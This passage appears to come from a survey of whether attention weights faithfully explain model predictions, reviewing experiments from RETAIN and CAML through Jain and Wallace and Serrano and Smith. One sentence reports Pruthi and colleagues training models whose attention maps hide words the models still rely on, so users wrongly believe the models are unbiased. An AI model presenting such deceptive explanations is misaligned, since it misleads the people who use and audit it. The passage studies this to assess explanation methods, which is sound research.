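Every operation after the weights is a sum or a product until the final function that turns the score into a probability. The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution for each code k in each visit j:

contribution = α_j · W(β_j ⊙ E_k) · x_jk

where E_k is the column of E for code k. Choi and colleagues recommend this quantity over α_j, which they say shows which visit was influential "but not why". The two can differ a lot. Suppose two visits have one code each and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the rest of the formula gives 0.2 for the first and −1 for the second. Their contributions are 0.14 and −0.3. The visit with the smaller weight has the larger effect, and it lowers the risk, which no attention weight can show because weights are never negative.

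This design lost almost no accuracy. Choi and colleagues predicted heart failure from 18 months of records, using 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 who did not. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who developed heart failure than to one who didn't. RETAIN and an ordinary recurrent network both scored 0.871, standard attention over recurrent states scored 0.862, and logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of code counts, scored 0.790.

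To show how the explanation works, they plotted the contributions for one patient, who had skin problems and later heart problems. The skin codes contributed little and the recent heart codes a lot. When they reversed the order of the visits, the predicted risk dropped from 24.7 to 9.0 per cent. When they added two medicines for irregular heartbeat to the original record, the medicines contributed negatively and the predicted risk dropped to 21.7 per cent.

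Reversing the visits is a real test because it changes the input and measures the effect. It also shows a limit of the contributions. Choi and colleagues calculate them with α and β held fixed, but both depend on the whole record. The reversed record contained the same codes, so only changes in α and β could have cut the risk by nearly two thirds. Choi and colleagues say their design gives "a considerable portion of the prediction responsibility" to the networks that generate the weights, and the contributions don't explain what those networks do.

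The list also includes CAML, a model that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) describes the model, which has a convolutional encoder instead of a recurrent one. Each of the 8,922 possible codes has its own learned query and so its own set of weights over the text. Attention improved accuracy, as an average of 71 per cent of CAML's eight highest-ranked codes were correct, compared with 58 per cent for a similar network without attention.

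Mullenbach and colleagues argue that such a system "should be able to explain why it predicted each code". They treat the four words with the largest weight as the most influential in the prediction, and show them with five words on either side. To test the explanations, they asked a physician to judge the snippets for 100 predicted codes without revealing which method had chosen them. The physician marked every snippet that adequately explained the code and could mark some as highly informative.

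| How the snippet was chosen | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Mullenbach and colleagues claim in their abstract that attention "identifies meaningful explanations for each code assignment". In this test, more than half of CAML's snippets were not marked "informative". The method based on official descriptions did about as well, even though it uses no model and only finds the words most similar to the description. It had one advantage, because the researchers left out the cases where it found no match, about 12 per cent of all summary-code pairs.

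The similar scores show that the physician's marks measure whether a snippet is a good reason for giving a patient a code, which may not be the model's reason for predicting it. The model can also rely on a snippet that isn't a good reason. For systolic heart failure, CAML picked out a passage about a leaking heart valve, which the physician didn't mark as informative but which may still have led CAML to the code. Logistic regression found a phrase about "systolic dysfunction" that the physician rated highly informative.

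Some newer models still use attention this way. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads the facts of a legal case and predicts which laws apply, such as sections of the Indian Penal Code. For each predicted law, the system presents the sentences with the largest weights as "most responsible" for the prediction. An existing language model encodes each sentence separately, so each weight belongs to one sentence alone, much as in RETAIN.

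Pawar and colleagues want the explanations to give users confidence and to help them discard wrong predictions, because a predicted law with an unconvincing explanation is more likely to be wrong. Users can discard wrong predictions this way only if the highlighted sentences look less relevant when the prediction is wrong. If the system highlights a relevant-looking sentence either way, the explanation will raise confidence in wrong predictions too. Pawar and colleagues evaluate the explanations with people and with an automated test that changes the input, so they don't rely on the weights alone.

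### Tools that let users change something

*Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) is an interactive tool for translation models that lets a user try alternatives and see what the model would have done, which a printed attention map can't show. It draws attention as lines between source and target words, with wider lines for larger weights. It also shows the most probable next words, the partial translations that beam search considered, and the training examples whose hidden states are closest to the current one.

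Their main example is a German sentence that means "The longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets". The model wrote "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", leaving out "dunkel", the word for "dark". The user goes through the possible causes one at a time:

- The encoder state for "dunkel" is close to states from training sentences with similar uses of the word, so the encoder seems to work.
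- The decoder states around the error resemble those that led to "dark" or "darker" in training.
- After "gets", the line to "dunkel" is very wide, so the user concludes that attention is working too.
- The model gave "to" only a slightly higher probability than "dark".
- Beam search never considered "dark".

The user then clicks on "dark" to force the model to use it at that point, and the rest of the translation is correct. Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the error most likely occurred because the search kept too few alternatives.

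The model chose "to", although the very wide attention line to "dunkel" would have led someone who saw only the lines to expect "dark". The click gave better evidence because it changed one word and showed the result, but it tested the search rather than the attention. To test whether the decoder relied on the state for "dunkel", the user would have to change that state or its attention weight.

Jesse Vig's BertViz, released in 2019, draws similar lines for transformers, which compute many sets of weights for the same text. The user can enter a different sentence and choose which layer and set of weights to display. This makes it easy to find a striking pattern and overlook the many sets that don't have it.

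### How drawing choices change a map

Anyone who draws an attention map has to choose a scale, may hide small weights, and may have to combine several sets of weights into one. Suppose a film review of 20 words ends with "waste of time". The weight is 0.12 for "waste", 0.09 each for "of" and "time", and about 0.04 for each of the other 17 words. The table shows how strongly the words are shaded under four common rules.

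| Rule | "waste" | "of" and "time" | Each other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade equals weight | 12% | 9% | 4% |
| Largest weight gets full shade | 100% | 75% | 34% |
| Largest gets full shade, smallest gets none | 100% | 62% | 0% |
| Full shade above 0.05, none below | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With the first rule, the page looks almost blank, as if the model had used the whole review fairly evenly. With the last, the model's output seems to depend on only three words, but those words have just 30 per cent of the weight, and the map hides the rest.

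Now suppose these weights are the average of two sets. Many models, including the one by Pawar and colleagues, can compute several sets. In the first set, "waste" has 0.22 and "of" and "time" have 0.02 each. In the second, "waste" has 0.02 and the other two have 0.16 each. At the 0.05 threshold, the first map highlights only "waste" and the second only "of time". The averaged map highlights all three words, a pattern that neither set has.

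No rule for turning weights into shades suits every text. In a discharge summary of about 1,500 words, an even share of the weight is 0.0007 per word, so a word with fifteen times that share would be invisible if the shade equalled the weight. CAML's snippets show only the position with the most weight, so the physician would have seen the same snippet whether it had half of the weight or 1 per cent.

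Showing attention on a photograph also involves a choice to blur the weights. The captioning model has 196 attention weights, which would appear as 196 plain squares if enlarged without blur. Blurring turns them into a smooth glow that can seem to follow an object's outline more closely than the weights do.

### The argument from weights to explanation

None of this shows that a carefully drawn map, with its scale stated and nothing hidden, fails to explain an output. The best case for such a map has three premises and a conclusion drawn from them:

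1. The weights are part of the computation and not something added afterwards.
2. They are shares of a whole.
3. An item with a large share contributed more to the output.
4. So the map shows why the model produced the output.

The first premise is true, and it gives attention weights an advantage over some other explanations, because an attention weight multiplies a vector that the model goes on to use. Pawar and colleagues also test a method that asks a large language model whether a law applies and why. The model's written reason may be convincing, but nothing in the method ensures that it reflects the computation behind the answer.

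The second premise is also true for softmax weights, as long as they are taken as shares of the context vector and not of the output. The decoder's own state also affects the next word, and in the captioning model β can shrink the whole context vector.

The dispute is about the third premise. Jain and Wallace say that it is an assumption implicit in the claims they list and that, as far as they know, nobody had formally evaluated it. There is a good argument for it. If a hidden state h_j changes by a small amount δ and the weights stay fixed, the context vector changes by α_j · δ. The same change therefore has six times the effect if the state's weight is 0.6 instead of 0.1.

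But this argument compares equal changes to the hidden states. Each state adds α_j · h_j to the average, which also depends on the state itself, and later layers may respond strongly to one part of it and hardly at all to another. RETAIN's formula accounts for this by multiplying the weight by everything that comes after it, while standard maps show only the weight.

Even if the premise held for hidden states, it might not hold for words, and the map shades each word by the weight on its hidden state. In a recurrent encoder, the state at "waste" also contains information about the words around it. A large weight there could mean that the model used "waste", "what a waste of time" or something from earlier in the review, and the shading would be the same in each case.

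## Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse the two. The physician who judged CAML's snippets could tell whether a passage was a good reason for giving a patient a code, but not whether CAML had predicted the code because of it.

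### One property without the other

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator, added to a classifier, whose explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. The generator learns from reasons people wrote for a set of decisions, and its training rewards sentences that resemble those reasons, whatever the classifier computed. For example, a classifier might label a film review positive because it is long, while the generator writes that the reviewer enjoyed the acting. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that such an explanation may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

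An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. In one question that Mudrakarta and colleagues tested, the word "at" made the Neural Programmer move to the next row of a table. This seems a poor reason to change rows, but removing the word changed the answer. More generally, Kadem and Zheng (2026) write in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that a model may solve a problem by a valid method that people find unintuitive.

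A printout of every parameter and calculation in a model would leave nothing out, but no one could follow it. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) therefore say in *Is Attention Explanation?* that any explanation must be somewhat transparent to its user. Otherwise the most faithful explanation would be the model itself.

### Why approval cannot measure faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility, because someone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject tests that rely on correct answers supplied by people, because those answers reflect what the model should do, and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too.

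An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so they make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Pawar and colleagues hope that unconvincing explanations will help users discard wrongly predicted laws. Even if this works, it wouldn't show that the highlighted sentences led to the predictions.

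Jacovi and Goldberg hold that attention needs the same tests as any other explanation, even though some researchers had called it "inherently interpretable".

### Faithfulness in degrees

In 2020 researchers had no standard test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use, which they don't necessarily endorse:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
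- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

The dispute over whether an explanation must be unique involves the first two assumptions. Attention maps and other heat maps rely on the third. If it holds, deleting the most strongly highlighted words should change the prediction, and deleting the least highlighted ones should not.

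Researchers mostly used these assumptions to show that a method was not faithful, which takes only one counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that researchers will always find one. An explanation approximates the reasoning it describes and contains less information, so the two must differ for some inputs. For example, a map with one weight per word can't show that two words mattered only in combination.

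Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. One approach is to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, since the method might be good enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. Another is to measure it for particular inputs, so that people could rely on some of a method's explanations even if others are wrong. They leave developing a scale as a challenge for other researchers.

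### Predicting the model's behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call an explanation faithful if someone who reads it can better predict the model's answers to similar questions. In their test, this observer is another language model. It sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question, and predicts how the first model will answer the new question. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. If A_0 and A_1 are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the score is

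gain = (A_1 − A_0) / (1 − A_0)

If the explanations raise the share from 75 to 80 per cent, the gain is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, so they removed a fifth of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative gain means the explanations were misleading.

Mayne and colleagues tested the written explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers, using 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers, with gains of 0.11 to 0.37 when averaged over five observers. However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne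 and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to measuring users' decisions doesn't apply here, because the observer has to predict the model's answer whether or not that answer is correct. Randomly highlighted words would help little, since they don't show which changes to the input would change the answer. But the score depends on the observer as well as the explanation. A complete printout of the model's calculations would produce no gain for an observer who couldn't follow it. An explanation can also help an observer predict the model's behaviour well without describing the computation, for example if its author had only studied many of the model's answers.

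A similar experiment would be easy to design for attention maps, which Mayne and colleagues did not test. Observers could read the film review that ends with "waste of time", with or without the shading, and predict how the model's score would change if another word replaced "waste".

### Predicting the effect of interventions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness for numerical scores, such as the importance of each input word. They work at Guide Labs and designed its language model, Steerling-8B, to satisfy a stricter version of this definition. The scores are faithful for a given type of intervention if they meet two conditions:

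1. Agreement: the change in the output that the scores predict differs from the measured change by at most a tolerance ξ.
2. Validity: training has prepared the model for this type of intervention.

For input words, the intervention replaces a word with a marker that means "missing". The word's score is how much this lowers the model's raw score for its output, before softmax. Steerling-8B is trained to fill in words hidden by such markers, so a missing word is a normal input for it. An ordinary review classifier is not trained on texts with gaps, so if its output changes when a word is missing, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of that word.

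With one missing word, agreement is automatic because the word's score is the measured change. Agreement is harder with several missing words. Suppose a review contains "waste" and "dull", and either word is enough for the model to call the review negative. Removing only "waste" lowers the raw score by 0.3, and removing only "dull" lowers it by 0.2. The sum predicts a drop of 0.5 when both are removed, but the real drop might be 3. This is the independence problem in Jacovi and Goldberg's third assumption, and here the definition gives the size of the error.

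An attention weight of 0.4 doesn't predict any particular change in the output, so this definition can't apply to an attention map until someone adds a rule for converting weights into predicted changes. The contributions in RETAIN, the medical records model, come closer to meeting the definition, but they predict the effect of removing a code only if α and β stay the same.

Both definitions allow degrees of faithfulness, through the size of the gain or the choice of tolerance, and neither requires anyone to judge whether an explanation looks right.

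### Where people look in a photograph

Other researchers have compared attention maps directly with people's choices. These comparisons measure plausibility, by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), Das, Agrawal and colleagues studied models that answer questions about photographs. They showed people a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen just enough of it for someone else to answer the question. The sharpened regions formed a map of human attention. About 800 people produced maps for 58,475 training examples and 1,374 validation examples.

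To check the maps, Das and colleagues asked a second group to answer the questions from the partly sharpened photographs. This group's accuracy was 78.7 per cent, compared with 80.0 per cent for people who saw the original photographs, so the sharpened regions contained nearly everything a person needed. When the first group had not seen the answer, the second group's accuracy was only 75.2 per cent. Without the answer, someone counting players, for example, might find two, stop sharpening and miss a third.

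Das and colleagues then reduced each human map and each model's attention map to a 14 by 14 grid, ranked the 196 squares and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also included a program that predicts where people look when they view a photograph without being asked a question. The second column of results leaves out every human map that correlated positively with a map of the centre of the picture.

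| Compared with human maps | All maps | Without centred maps |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Co-attention network, question level | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Program that predicts free viewing | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Other people's maps | 0.62 | not reported |

The free-viewing program matched the human maps about twice as well as the attention models did, although it was not given the question. Its advantage came from a strong bias toward the centre of the image, where human maps also tend to be brighter. When the centred maps were excluded, the attention models did better than the program, but they still matched the human maps very weakly.

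The two attention models answered 58.9 and 62.1 per cent of the questions correctly. They may have used different regions from the ones people used, or their weights may not show which regions they used. They may also have answered partly from the question alone. The correlations can't distinguish between these possibilities. A low correlation makes a map less plausible, but it doesn't show that the map is unfaithful.

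### Words people highlight in reviews

The match seems closer for text. Sen and colleagues (2020) asked people to highlight the words important for classifying reviews. Bibal and colleagues report that agreement on this task was around 70 per cent and that the attention weights of bidirectional recurrent networks matched human attention fairly well, especially for words the annotators agreed on. The 70 per cent is hard to interpret without a baseline. If it is the share of words on which two people made the same choice, two people who each highlighted a random fifth of the words would agree on 68 per cent.

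Judging a few highlighted words is easier than choosing them. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) showed judges the three words with the largest weights in each of 200 examples and asked whether these words were relevant to the model's prediction. Bibal and colleagues report that agreement between the judges was above 0.8 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and take this as a sign that the highest-weighted words can form a plausible explanation. However, judges can also agree that words are irrelevant, so the figure doesn't show how often they found the words relevant.

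A good match suggests that readers will find a map reasonable, and that the network has learned to give larger weights to words that matter for the task. It doesn't show that the prediction depended on those words. According to Bibal and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models whose attention maps hide words the models still rely on, which misleads users into thinking the models are unbiased.

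A closer match to human attention does not always mean a better model. Sood and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, compared attention weights with records of people's eye movements as they read texts to answer questions. LSTM and convolutional models performed better when their attention was more similar to people's. This did not hold for XLNet, a transformer, which performed best.

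### Attention and word alignments

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared the attention weights of recurrent translation models from the University of Edinburgh with word alignments from fast-align, a conventional alignment program. The table shows how often the source word chosen by fast-align had the largest weight, and that word's average share of the weight.

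| Languages | Largest weight on aligned word | Share of weight on aligned word |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

For five of the six models, the largest weight was on the aligned word about three quarters of the time. Some mismatches may be fast-align's mistakes, since no person checked the alignments, but those mistakes can't explain the German-to-English result. In the map Koehn and Knowles printed for this model, all the weights appeared to be one position away from the aligned word. The translations were still good, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation. They had also seen equally large mismatches with other training data.

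A reader who didn't know German would have no reason to suspect a problem, because both the map and the translation look orderly. Perhaps the decoder got what it needed from the neighbouring word's vector, which also carries information about the rest of the sentence. If so, the map's labels are misleading.

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, compared attention weights with alignments that people had made for 508 pairs of German and English sentences. They trained two models to translate from German to English, one of which fed each attention result into the decoder's next step. This model translated these sentences better, with a BLEU score of 27.18 against 23.85. Its attention weights also matched the alignments better, with an alignment error rate of 0.37 against 0.60. The alignment program GIZA++ had an error rate of 0.31.

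This comparison suggests that attention closer to the alignments goes with better translation. On average, 54 per cent of the weight was on aligned words, but the share was 73 per cent for numbers, 68 per cent for nouns, 49 per cent for verbs and 36 per cent for particles such as "off" and "up". Yet the better model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns. For verbs, there was also little correlation between the weights' distance from the alignment and the model's prediction error. The correlation was higher for nouns.

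Ghader and Monz conclude that the model needs to attend to other words to translate a verb. Of the weight not on a verb's aligned words, 16 per cent was on adverbs and negation, and 9 per cent each on auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. This makes sense because a verb's subject and object can help determine its meaning. It might also explain why training attention to match alignments had given mixed results.

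But these results don't show that the model used the other words. Another 14 per cent of the weight was on punctuation, which is less likely to help with a verb. Ghader and Monz also gave the decoder the correct preceding words of the translation when they measured prediction, and verbs may be easier to guess from those. To test whether the model used a verb's subject or object, they would have had to remove the weight from that word and see whether the prediction became worse.

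Attention weights that look wrong as an alignment can still contain information about the model's predictions. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that the weights in transformer translation models systematically produce alignment errors because they fall mainly on uninformative source tokens. They argue that the models use these tokens to control how much the source sentence and the translation so far each contribute to the next word. A large weight on a full stop might then mean that the model is relying mostly on the words it has already written. A bilingual reader would probably see this weight as a mistake, but if Ferrando and Costa-jussà are right, it is useful evidence about the prediction to someone who knows how to interpret it.

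## Agreement with other measures of word importance

If words with large attention weights contribute more to the output, ranking words by weight should give roughly the same order as ranking them by their effect on the output. Jain and Wallace compared such rankings in their 2019 paper before they tried replacing the weights.

### Leave-one-out and gradients

An importance measure scores how much each word affects the output. The simplest is leave-one-out, which deletes one word, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Jain and Wallace measured the change as half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities p(c):

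Δ_t = ½ · Σ_c |p(c | text without word t) − p(c | text)|

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and a 0.60 probability without the word "dull". Removing the word raises the probability of "positive" from 0.10 to 0.40, so Δ for "dull" is ½ · (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30.

The other common measure uses gradients. The model receives each word as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary. The word's score is the absolute value of the derivative of the output y with respect to that 1:

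g_t = |∂y/∂x_t|

A word's gradient score is the rate at which the output would change if the word's vector grew or shrank slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all the words, whereas leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time, needs a separate run for each. The two measures can differ because a derivative describes only small changes, and deleting a word is a large one.

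### Kendall's rank correlation

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose a review consists of the four words "dull waste of time":

| Word | Attention weight | Leave-one-out change |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| waste | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| of | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| time | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Four words form six pairs. Both columns put "waste" above "of" and "time", and "dull" and "time" above "of", so they agree on four pairs. They disagree on "dull" and "waste" and on "dull" and "time". The correlation is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

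τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

A τ of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation. If there are no ties, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which is two thirds here.

### Jain and Wallace's experiment

The main model had a bidirectional LSTM as its encoder, one layer of soft attention over the hidden states and one output layer. Jain and Wallace trained it on three kinds of task:

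- classification of film reviews, tweets about side effects of drugs, sports posts, news stories and hospital discharge summaries into two classes;
- question answering, with CNN news articles and three of the bAbI tasks;
- inference (SNLI), where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

A comparison model used an encoder that transforms each word's vector separately, so each hidden state contains information about only one word. This model classified texts about as well as the LSTM but was much worse at answering questions.

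The table shows the mean τ between attention weights and each importance measure. Where there are several figures, each is for one class. The weights came from the additive score, and results with the dot product were generally similar.

| Data set | Average words | Gradients, LSTM | Gradients, separate words | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
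| Film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Drug tweets | 20 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.40 |
| Hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| World or business news | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Type of anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| CNN questions | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
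| bAbI, task 1 | 8 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| bAbI, task 2 | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| bAbI, task 3 | 421 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 14 | 0.36, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.59, 0.53 | 0.44, 0.43, 0.44 |

On the classification sets, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTM and 0.65 to 0.81 when each word was encoded separately. Attention and gradients put 54 to 74 per cent of word pairs in the same order for the LSTM, where chance would give 50, and 83 to 91 per cent when words were encoded separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower for the LSTM because its hidden states mix information from many words.

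Nearly all the correlations on long texts were statistically significant, but this is little evidence of agreement, because even a weak correlation is significant when the text is long enough. At the usual 5 per cent level, τ has to be about 0.33 for a text of 19 words but only 0.03 for one of 1,858 words.

### Gradients with the attention held fixed

Changing a word changes both the hidden states and the attention weights, and both affect the weighted average. Jain and Wallace counted only the change in hidden states when they computed gradients, because they wanted to know how much the output changes if a word changes slightly but keeps the weight shown in the map. As a result, a word that matters mainly because it shifts weight to other words gets a low score.

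This choice also builds some agreement into the model with separate words. In that model, a word's vector reaches the output only through its own hidden state h_t, which enters the context vector c multiplied by α_t. With the weights fixed, the gradient is

g_t = α_t · |∂y/∂c · ∂h_t/∂x_t|

The attention weight is therefore a factor in the score that Jain and Wallace compared it with. Leave-one-out avoids this problem because the model recomputes its weights after each deletion. The correlation with leave-one-out was also higher for separate words than for the LSTM, by about 0.375 on average, so the built-in agreement can't fully explain the difference between the two models.

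### Noise among unimportant words

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally. In the four-word example, suppose the leave-one-out changes for "of" and "time" were swapped, to 0.03 and 0.01. Neither word matters much, but τ would fall from 0.33 to 0. A discharge summary of 1,858 words has about 1.7 million pairs, and in most of them neither word is likely to affect the diagnosis. Low correlations could come from such pairs even if attention correctly identified the few important words.

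Jain and Wallace acknowledge this weakness but give two reasons to doubt that it explains their result. First, noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet these two measures agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Inference was the only exception. Second, noise should affect the model that processes words separately as much as the LSTM.

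These reasons are good but inconclusive. Gradients and leave-one-out both measure how the output responds to a word, so they may agree even about words with tiny effects, while the attention weights of those words are arbitrary. Jain and Wallace accept that attention might agree well with the other measures on the few most important words. They did not test this because it would require choosing how many words to count and comparing two lists that contain different words.

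Bibal and colleagues report that Meister and colleagues (2021) found that training a model to put nearly all its attention weight on a few words generally lowered the correlation between attention and other measures. One might have hoped that this training would reduce the noise.

Jain and Wallace add that how high the correlation should be is subjective, and that they tested only a few kinds of attention and no translation models. According to Bibal and colleagues, Jain and Wallace's best-known critics, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), still accepted this result and its set-up. The critics objected to the experiments with replaced weights.

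### Removing one weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights rank the vectors that enter the attention layer by importance, without considering the words themselves. This is an easier test for attention because information that the encoder has moved from one word to another can't count against it.

A vector was removed by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others to sum to 1. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first leaves 0.6 and 0.4. Without rescaling, the average would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training, and the model might behave unusually for that reason alone.

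The experiments used four collections of texts: Yahoo questions and IMDB film reviews, with ten classes each, and Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five each. Some models had a single attention layer over all the words. Others had one attention layer that combined the words of each sentence and a second over the sentences. For these models, the test removed sentences. Both designs came in three versions, with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder that combines only neighbouring items, and with no encoder.

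In the first test, Serrano and Smith removed either the vector with the largest weight or one chosen at random. Removing the highest-weighted vector nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and most exceptions occurred when the two weights were close. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, removing one vector often had almost the same effect as removing the other.

They also counted how often each removal changed the decision, meaning the class with the highest probability. Serrano and Smith give these percentages for the recurrent model with attention over sentences:

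| Decision changes after removing | Yahoo | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the largest weight | 8.7 | 12.2 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| only the random weight | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| either one | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| neither | 89.6 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was usually the removal of the largest weight, nearly nine times as often as the other on IMDB and nearly three times as often on Amazon. This supports attention as a measure of importance. But removing the sentence with the largest weight left the decision unchanged in 86 to 91 per cent of texts, even though these texts averaged only 4 to 16 sentences. This may be partly because sentences in a text repeat the same information. If several sentences of a question are about sport, any one of them is enough to classify it.

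### Removing weights until the decision changes

To deal with repetition, Serrano and Smith removed vectors one after another until the decision changed. If a ranking puts the most important vectors first, this should take few removals. The ideal comparison would be with the smallest set whose removal changes the decision, but finding it means trying every subset, and even 20 vectors have over a million. They compared four orders instead:

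- random order;
- attention weight, largest first;
- the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, largest first;
- this gradient multiplied by the weight.

The last order ranks by the product of each weight and the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Suppose one sentence has a weight of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.05, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.09, so the second sentence comes first despite its smaller weight.

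Ordering by attention often did better than random order but clearly worse than ordering by gradients. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder (four for each data set), the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered texts where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often helped a little more, but the gradient alone did almost as well.

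The gradient order has an advantage in this test because it uses the same output that the test is meant to change. Serrano and Smith don't claim that it is the best order. The existence of a smaller set is enough to show that the attention order included vectors the decision didn't depend on, or ranked more important ones too low.

In the recurrent models with attention over words, changing the decision took surprisingly many removals under every order. These texts often have hundreds of words, and softmax usually gives only a few of them a large weight, so the removed words often included many with tiny weights. A map of the weights therefore seems to offer a shorter explanation than the removals support. Even a correct list of hundreds of words would be hard to use as an explanation.

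The models without an encoder needed far fewer removals. For these models, attention did as well as gradients or better, although the product of the two often needed fewer removals than either. This matches the high correlations that Jain and Wallace found for separate words. However, dropping the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on the design and the data set.

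Serrano and Smith tested only classification. In translation, where the output can be any of thousands of words, removing almost any attention weight might change the output, so we would learn little from counting how many removals that takes.

### A masking test that attention passed

Researchers still use this kind of test, and attention sometimes passes it. *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) describes a model that forecasts a patient's next measurements, such as heart rate or lactate, from irregular hospital records. For each variable, the model keeps the latest value, its recent slope and the time since the last measurement. Attention then combines information across variables.

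Joshi and Hauskrecht removed the three variables with the largest weights, rescaled the remaining weights and measured the squared error of the forecasts. On intensive-care records with 37 variables, the error rose by 0.0417, an almost twentyfold increase on the model's normal error of about 0.0023. Removing the three variables with the smallest weights lowered the error by about 0.00001. The effect of removing the top three varied between forecasts, from a 19 per cent increase in error for troponin I, a sign of heart damage, to an error about 130 times as large for blood oxygen saturation.

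They conclude that the weights are faithful. The result does show that the forecasts depend heavily on the variables with the largest weights. But removing three weights close to zero can hardly change a weighted average, so attention would pass the second half of the test in almost any model. They also didn't compare the weights with another way of ordering the variables. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, attention did well in the easier comparison of the largest weight with a random one, but failed the comparison with gradients.

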